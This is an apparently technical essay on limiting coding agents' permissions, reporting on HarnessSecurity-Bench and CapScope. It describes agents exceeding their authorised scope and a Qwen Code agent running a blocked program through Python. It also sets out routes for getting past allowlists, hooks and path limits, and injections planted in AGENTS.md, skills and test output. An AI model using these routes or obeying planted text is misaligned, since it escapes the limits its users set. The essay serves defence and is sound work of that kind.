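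Part of the release-notes skill can still be handled as data. The planning model, working from the user's request, could collect the merged changes and pass them, with the skill's style guide, to a quarantined model. That model would write the notes into a variable, and the planning model would post them to the project the user named. An instruction to upload the configuration file would fail because the quarantined model has neither the file nor a tool for sending it.

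This doesn't work for a skill that has to choose the agent's steps, such as one for diagnosing a failed build. Such a skill is better treated as a party with limited authority of its own, like Ben in the earlier example. The harness could run it in a subagent whose input contains only the skill, the user's request and the material for the job. Every tool call the subagent makes would have to stay within the skill's scope. The main agent would receive the result in a variable, so the skill's small scope wouldn't restrict its other work.

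The user would have to delegate that scope. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specify how a person can give another party permission for one action. The grant can't exceed the person's own authority, and their running system doesn't support such grants yet. *AIRGuard* (2026) has a similar rule for individual steps, which may narrow the authority granted for a task but not expand it.

A subagent with permission to write the draft can still write a false one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it would be a misuse of authority already granted.

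## Restricting a model that finds another path

A team that forbids its agent to publish outside the issue tracker wants to prevent this no matter which command the agent uses. But a harness mostly checks one tool call at a time, so a model may be able to publish elsewhere through calls that the rules permit. In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents had exceeded their authorised scope without any outside attacker.

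### A test for combined operations

A scope holds only if no combination of permitted operations produces the forbidden effect. Let *A* be the set of operations the model may perform, and let *A*\* be every finite sequence of them. If Eff(*s*) is the set of effects that a sequence *s* can have, the scope holds against a forbidden effect *f* when

*f* ∉ Eff(*s*) for every *s* in *A*\*

This is stricter than checking each operation separately. Suppose the agent may edit the project's source files and run its tests. Neither permission explicitly covers network access, but the test command executes the source files, so the agent could write code that uploads the release notes and then run the tests. Because permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, anyone who adds one has to check it against those already granted.

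The table shows the test applied to four rules meant to stop uploads to other websites. The last rule is assumed to cover every process the agent can use.

| Rule | Web-fetching tool | `curl` in the shell | A Python script |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Deny the web-fetching tool | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Also deny shell commands that start with `curl` | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Deny the web-fetching tool and allow only `git`, `npm test` and `python` in the shell | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
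| Allow connections only to the tracker | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

### Why command names fail the test

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so a rule that allows `python` approves the command without limiting what the script does. The harness could check the script before running it, but the script may load more code as it runs, and no checker can determine in advance what every possible program will do.

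Removing Python from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because test runners execute the project's code and package managers can run installation scripts. A coding agent can hardly do its job without any of these, so a useful list of allowed commands will nearly always contain something that behaves like an interpreter.

Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that a deny rule matches a command as written, and recommends the sandbox for network limits that don't depend on the command's text. In manual mode, Claude Code also prompts the user before running a shell command it can't fully analyse, even if an allow rule covers part of the command. This closes some gaps, although sandboxed commands can run without that prompt. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, none of Claude Code's permission rules constrain a shell subprocess once it is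 running.

### Why a rule on the resource can pass

A rule on the resource applies to any program that opens a file or a connection. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools, which run inside its own process, or through the shell tool and every program it starts. A rule on the file tools leaves the shell path open. An operating-system limit on the shell covers Python, git and anything else the model starts there.

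Such a rule passes the test only if it covers every route to the resource. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers, so a model whose shell has no network access may still be able to publish through a server's tool. The team also has to check what each server can do.

The service that owns the resource can also apply the rule. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy handles all traffic to GitHub. According to Anthropic, it rejects branch deletions and any push of something other than a branch, such as a tag, regardless of how the git command is worded. However, the proxy leaves decisions about ordinary pushes to GitHub, so a session can bypass a branch's protection rule if the user's access allows it.

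Even then, a rule on hosts can't stop the model from copying a private file into a note on the tracker. Preventing that requires data labels or keeping the file out of the model's reach.

### Hooks as guards

Many users treat hooks as guards because a hook that runs before each tool call can cancel the call. The hook receives only the tool's name, its arguments and a few details of the session. Like a rule on command text, it has no information about what a command does once it is running. Anthropic advises users to set hard limits in the permission system rather than in a hook's best-effort `if` filter, which is sound because a permission rule has no script that can crash or fail to start. But a deny rule on a shell command only ensures that Claude Code reliably refuses text that matches it, so a hard limit on an effect that several commands can produce has to come from the sandbox.

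Some details of Claude Code make guard hooks less reliable than they look:

- The condition `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the working directory. A project with several `src` folders needs `Edit(**/src/**)`.
- If a guard calls a tool on an MCP server and the tool returns an error, the model's call goes ahead. The same happens if the server isn't connected.
- A guard with a `Bash` matcher can deny a command that the Monitor tool starts, but any rewritten command it returns has no effect. A guard that removes the dangerous part of a command instead of refusing it would therefore do nothing there.

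Hooks do have one advantage over a single list of rules: they can restrict each subagent differently. Claude Code runs the same hooks inside subagents, and each event includes fields that identify the subagent making the call. A guard could use these fields to let one subagent edit source files while refusing the same edit from another.

### How HarnessSecurity-Bench tested the limits

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, published in October 2026, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (not the team behind SemaClaw) measured how well the limits built into coding agents work against a misled model. They first surveyed 40 harnesses, classing 27 as open-source and 13 as closed-source. They identified ten kinds of security mechanism, and three language models and two researchers rated each mechanism in each harness.

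Of the 400 combinations, 205 had a confirmed implementation and 83 had none. For the other 112, the evidence was too thin or contradictory to tell whether one existed. More than half of the confirmed mechanisms (109) stay off until the user turns them on. Outsiders can learn much less about closed-source products, where 53% of the combinations remained unresolved, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

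Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 21 coding tasks and adapted two from an existing collection. Each task has a legitimate request that the agent can complete without doing anything forbidden. The researchers then planted misleading material where the agent would find it, such as in documentation, tool descriptions or database records, to present an unauthorised action as a normal step. One task was to improve the retry schedule in a job scheduler, and the researchers planted maintenance notes that described emptying the job queue as a required part of the repair.

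Every trial used GLM-5.2 and ran in a fresh container. The researchers ran each task ten times for each harness and setting, for 2,500 trials in total. They judged outcomes by checking files, databases, recorded events and the servers that might have received data. They didn't rely on the agent's own account, because an agent can say it refuses and still make the forbidden call.

### Results with each control off and on

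Attack success is the share of attack checks that found the forbidden effect. Task completion is the share of legitimate-work checks that passed. Each row includes only harnesses that allowed both settings.

| Control | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Task completion, off → on |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
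| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Path limits | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Auto-approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

Auto-approval is the only setting here that removes a barrier. When it was off, a separate language model reviewed the agent's permission requests, so the 29.2% figure doesn't reflect human review.

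Each control had its own two to four tasks, so the rows don't rank the controls. The differences between harnesses are more informative. The next table shows attack success for four of the controls, with the control off and then on.

| Harness | Command allowlist | MCP permissions | Path limits | Network isolation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | 95.0% → 80.0% | 100% → 48.3% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
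| Claude Code | 100% → 23.3% | 81.7% → 66.7% | 97.5% → 97.5% | 100% → 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% → 41.7% | 30.0% → 6.7% | 95.0% (always on) | 25.0% → 0% |
| gptme | 100% → 95.0% | 98.3% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 0% | 17.5% → 5.0% |
| Qwen Code | 93.3% → 18.3% | 93.3% → 66.7% | 92.5% → 90.0% | 50.0% → 0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 100% → 41.7% | 90.0% → 66.7% | 90.0% (always on) | 50.0% → 0% |

### Commands and tools that stayed available

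One trial with Qwen Code shows how an allowlist can fail. The planted material contained an instruction to run an unauthorised checking program. The allowlist rejected the program, but the agent finished the legitimate checks and then ran the same program through Python, which the list allowed. All three checks for the attack's success passed, as did all six checks on the user's task. In another trial, the agent completed the task without running the program, so the task did not require it.

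With the allowlist on, an average of 50.0% of attack checks still succeeded across the two tasks. The rate was 72% on the command-line parser task and 28% on the table-formatting task.

The same split is clearer with MCP permissions. In two of the three tasks, the attack needed a tool that the user's request didn't, and the control cut attack success from 83% to 8%. In the third, the agent had to reconcile business records through a database tool, and planted records contained arguments for deleting protected evidence and changing the platform's policies. Attack success fell only from 82% to 77%. Some database operations that the agent kept for its legitimate work could also make the forbidden changes.

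Command denylists greatly reduced attacks on one of the two tasks tested, where attack success fell from 83% to 2.5% in the four harnesses that let users change the list. No attacks succeeded on the other task in either setting, so it doesn't show whether denylists help. gptme has a built-in denylist that users can't turn off, and 24 of 30 attack checks on the first task succeeded despite it. A denylist works when somebody has anticipated the command, which is easier for a researcher who wrote the attack than for a user who hasn't seen it.

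The filter for planted instructions barely helped in gptme, the only harness that allowed a comparison. It searches tool outputs for explicit signs of an injection, but the planted material was written to look like routine procedure. Marking a project as untrusted stopped many attacks that relied on the project's configuration, but hardly affected one in which the agent downloaded and ran outside code. That attack still passed 78 of 80 checks in the four harnesses that would start with the project untrusted. Gemini CLI refused to open untrusted projects, which accounts for the entire drop in task completion with this setting.

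### Path limits in Codex and Claude Code

The average result for path limits doesn't represent any single harness. Path limits reduced attack success to zero in Codex and gptme. In Claude Code, 39 of 40 attack checks succeeded whether the limit was on or off. In Qwen Code, turning the limit on stopped only one more check. The permanent limits in Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot let through at least 90% of attack checks.

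Zhu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the products' documentation suggests a likely reason. In Codex, the researchers switched between a sandbox setting that permits writes only in the workspace and one that gives full access. The operating system enforces the workspace limit, so a script can't write elsewhere either.

Claude Code's ordinary folder boundary is a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, in manual mode Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it, but a shell command that the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". The planted material in these tasks led the agent to helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. If the researchers relied on the folder boundary or on path rules for the file tools, neither would have stopped those programs.

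This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the Claude Code setting it used for path limits. Claude Code's own sandbox should block such writes when turned on, since it covers every program the shell tool starts. The version also matters, because the researchers surveyed source code from an unofficial copy of Claude Code 2.1.88, and Anthropic's documentation now describes features of version 2.1.314.

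Codex got its perfect score with a setting that limits writes but leaves most files readable, so the score doesn't show that Codex would stop a model from reading a password file.

### What the stronger limits cost

Network isolation removed nearly all successful attacks but reduced task completion by 24.5 percentage points. With isolation on, 162 fewer task checks passed, and 161 of those required a network connection. Checks on the code itself hardly changed.

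In one task, the user asked the agent to repair a project's dependencies, which meant downloading packages from a registry. Installing them would also have triggered a planted step that sent data to the attacker's server. Claude Code's network limit blocked access to the registry, so neither the installation nor the planted step ran. All the checks on the repaired code still passed, but the user didn't get the installation they asked for.

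A rule that permitted connections only to the registry might have allowed the installation while still blocking the attacker's server. The rule would pass the test for combined operations in this case, provided the registry itself couldn't receive the stolen data. The trials don't show how much of the 24.5 points this rule would recover, but it seems the obvious setting to try before giving up on network limits.

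Read-only mode reduced task completion even more, by 34.0 points, mostly because the tasks required changes. It had little room to improve security, since only 8.3% of attack checks succeeded without it. A team could reasonably reserve it for requests such as code review, where any change to the project would be a mistake.

### What the benchmark can't measure

A successful attack check proves that the control leaves a path open, but a failed check shows only that GLM-5.2 didn't take such a path in that trial. The study tested no other model as the agent, and another model might find a path or ignore the planted material altogether. The harness rankings for text-based rules could therefore change with the model, while the results for an operating-system limit should depend on it less.

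Planted material misled the model in every attack, so the experiments don't measure how often a model departs from its scope when nobody is trying to mislead it. Even then, the open paths would still be available to the model.

Each trial's attack success is the share of its attack checks that are met. The scheduler task has five, including one for uploading a secret build token and one for deleting recovery snapshots. If a control stopped everything except the token upload, the trial would count as 20% attack success, although the attacker would have the token. A fall in attack success from 98% to 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all attacks failed completely.

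### CapScope's capabilities

Command allowlists and project-wide path rules also share a limitation that better matching can't fix. They apply to the whole task, and most tasks need some dangerous operation at some point. In an example from *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The test's output contains a planted note claiming that a signing key has changed and that the agent should replace it in the source code. Fixing the test requires editing source code, so a policy for the whole task has to allow edits, including the harmful one.

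Their system, CapScope, divides the task's permissions among several agents. The agent that runs the tests, and therefore reads the planted note, can't edit anything. Another agent can edit the source but doesn't run the tests.

Each permission is a capability, written Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a condition on a tool call's arguments. A capability covers a call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments satisfy *φ*. The harness keeps the capabilities outside the model's input, so no text the model reads can add one. These aren't quite the tokens Hardy proposed, because the model still refers to files by name and the harness looks up whether the model may use them.

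CapScope works as follows:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate call to a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates a job, it requests permissions for the subagent. CapScope may add some that the role normally needs, then drops anything outside the ceiling.
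4. Before every tool call, CapScope checks the capabilities of the particular agent that made it.

A requested capability with condition *φ*′ fits under an existing one with condition *φ* if they have the same effect type and

*φ*′(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*) for all arguments *a*

Permission to write in `src/` can thus become permission to write one file in `src/`, but never the reverse. If a task needs more than the ceiling allows, CapScope can ask the user to approve one more capability.

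The conditions check structured data, whereas many harnesses match text. CapScope resolves shortcuts and links to find a file's real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. It also splits compound commands into their parts and requires each part to be permitted, so permission to run `pytest`, a common test program, doesn't extend to a second command attached to it. CapScope refuses commands that insert the output of another command.

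Bouras and colleagues built CapScope as an extension for Pi. It acts as a guard by hooking the event that Pi fires before each tool call. They specify that a harness must store each agent's permissions separately and let the hook block a call before it runs. Claude Code's hooks can block calls and identify subagents, so a similar guard seems possible there.

### How CapScope performed

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. The researchers planted the same malicious request in five places: a README, an instruction file for agents (AGENTS.md), a skill, a source comment and the test output. The request was to run a program in the project or change one of its files, which might be reasonable in another task but wasn't needed for the repair. They ran each combination of project and place three times under each of four kinds of authorisation, for 300 runs, all with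 the model qwen3.5-flash. In every run, a main agent, a test runner, a code editor and a verifier shared the work.

| Authorisation | Runs with a successful attack | Repairs completed | Mean time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

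The denylist blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo` and access to SSH keys, but it made practically no difference. This is the opposite of the benchmark's result for denylists, probably because these attacks used ordinary operations that nobody would put on such a list.

A policy written for the task prevented some attacks by removing permissions that the repair didn't need. Most of the remaining improvement came from dividing permissions among agents. For example, planted skills succeeded in 7 of 15 runs under the task policy and in none under CapScope. The model still attempted the malicious action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so it hadn't become better at recognising the attack.

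All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways attacks can still succeed. A subagent may receive more access than its job needs, such as to a whole folder instead of one file. Planted text may also influence how the main agent describes a job, so that CapScope grants the permission the attacker wants. In either case, the action has to fall within the task's ceiling.

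CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In another two, the test runner worked out the correct edit, but it never reached the agent that could make it. The remaining three runs had passing tests but reached the time limit.

The extra time is a more serious concern. On average, runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs without limits, although CapScope's median was lower, at 208 seconds. In 27 runs, the model kept repeating the malicious request after a refusal. A user watching the session could have stopped the repeated requests, but the experiment allowed no human approval.

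### Combinations that CapScope permits

On its own, CapScope fails the test for combined operations. One agent may edit source files and another may run `pytest`, which executes those files with the user's privileges. Together, they could contact a website or delete files in another folder, although neither has a capability for that. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed command can run untrusted code and that the system still needs a sandbox underneath. They tested direct requests for the forbidden action, so the figure of 3 in 75 doesn't cover combined operations like these.

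CapScope has smaller gaps of the same kind. It ignores redirections, which send a command's output to a file, and relies on the sandbox to limit them. It also lets every agent use search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the folder named in the agent's reading capability, so the researchers don't claim that it protects secrets. Five small repairs with one model are also weak evidence of how CapScope would handle a large change to a real project, where the initial prediction is more likely to leave something out.

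CapScope keeps an agent's permissions until its session ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses this with PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that grants a temporary capability for one part of a task and removes it when that part ends. The model then has less time to combine that capability with other permissions.

For the release-notes plugin, the team could let one agent read the skill and write the draft, and give a second agent only the tool for creating a note. CapScope would first need to be extended, because its three effect types cover Pi's file and shell tools but not calls to an MCP server. The sandbox would let both agents' shell commands connect only to the tracker's address.

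### Checking a limit before relying on it

Zhu and colleagues recommend that harness makers test alternative paths to each protected operation, and repeat the tests whenever they change how tools or permissions work. They also want harnesses to display the security settings in force. A user who turned on a path limit in Claude Code might otherwise assume it works like the one in Codex.

A team can run a small version of this test itself. To check the rule against publishing elsewhere, it could set up its own server, leave it off the permitted list, and ask the agent to send a harmless marker there using its web tool, a shell command, a script and each MCP server that can make requests. Someone then checks the server's log, because the agent may overlook a successful upload or report it as a failure. If the marker arrived, the limit has failed, even if every call in the permission log was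 allowed.
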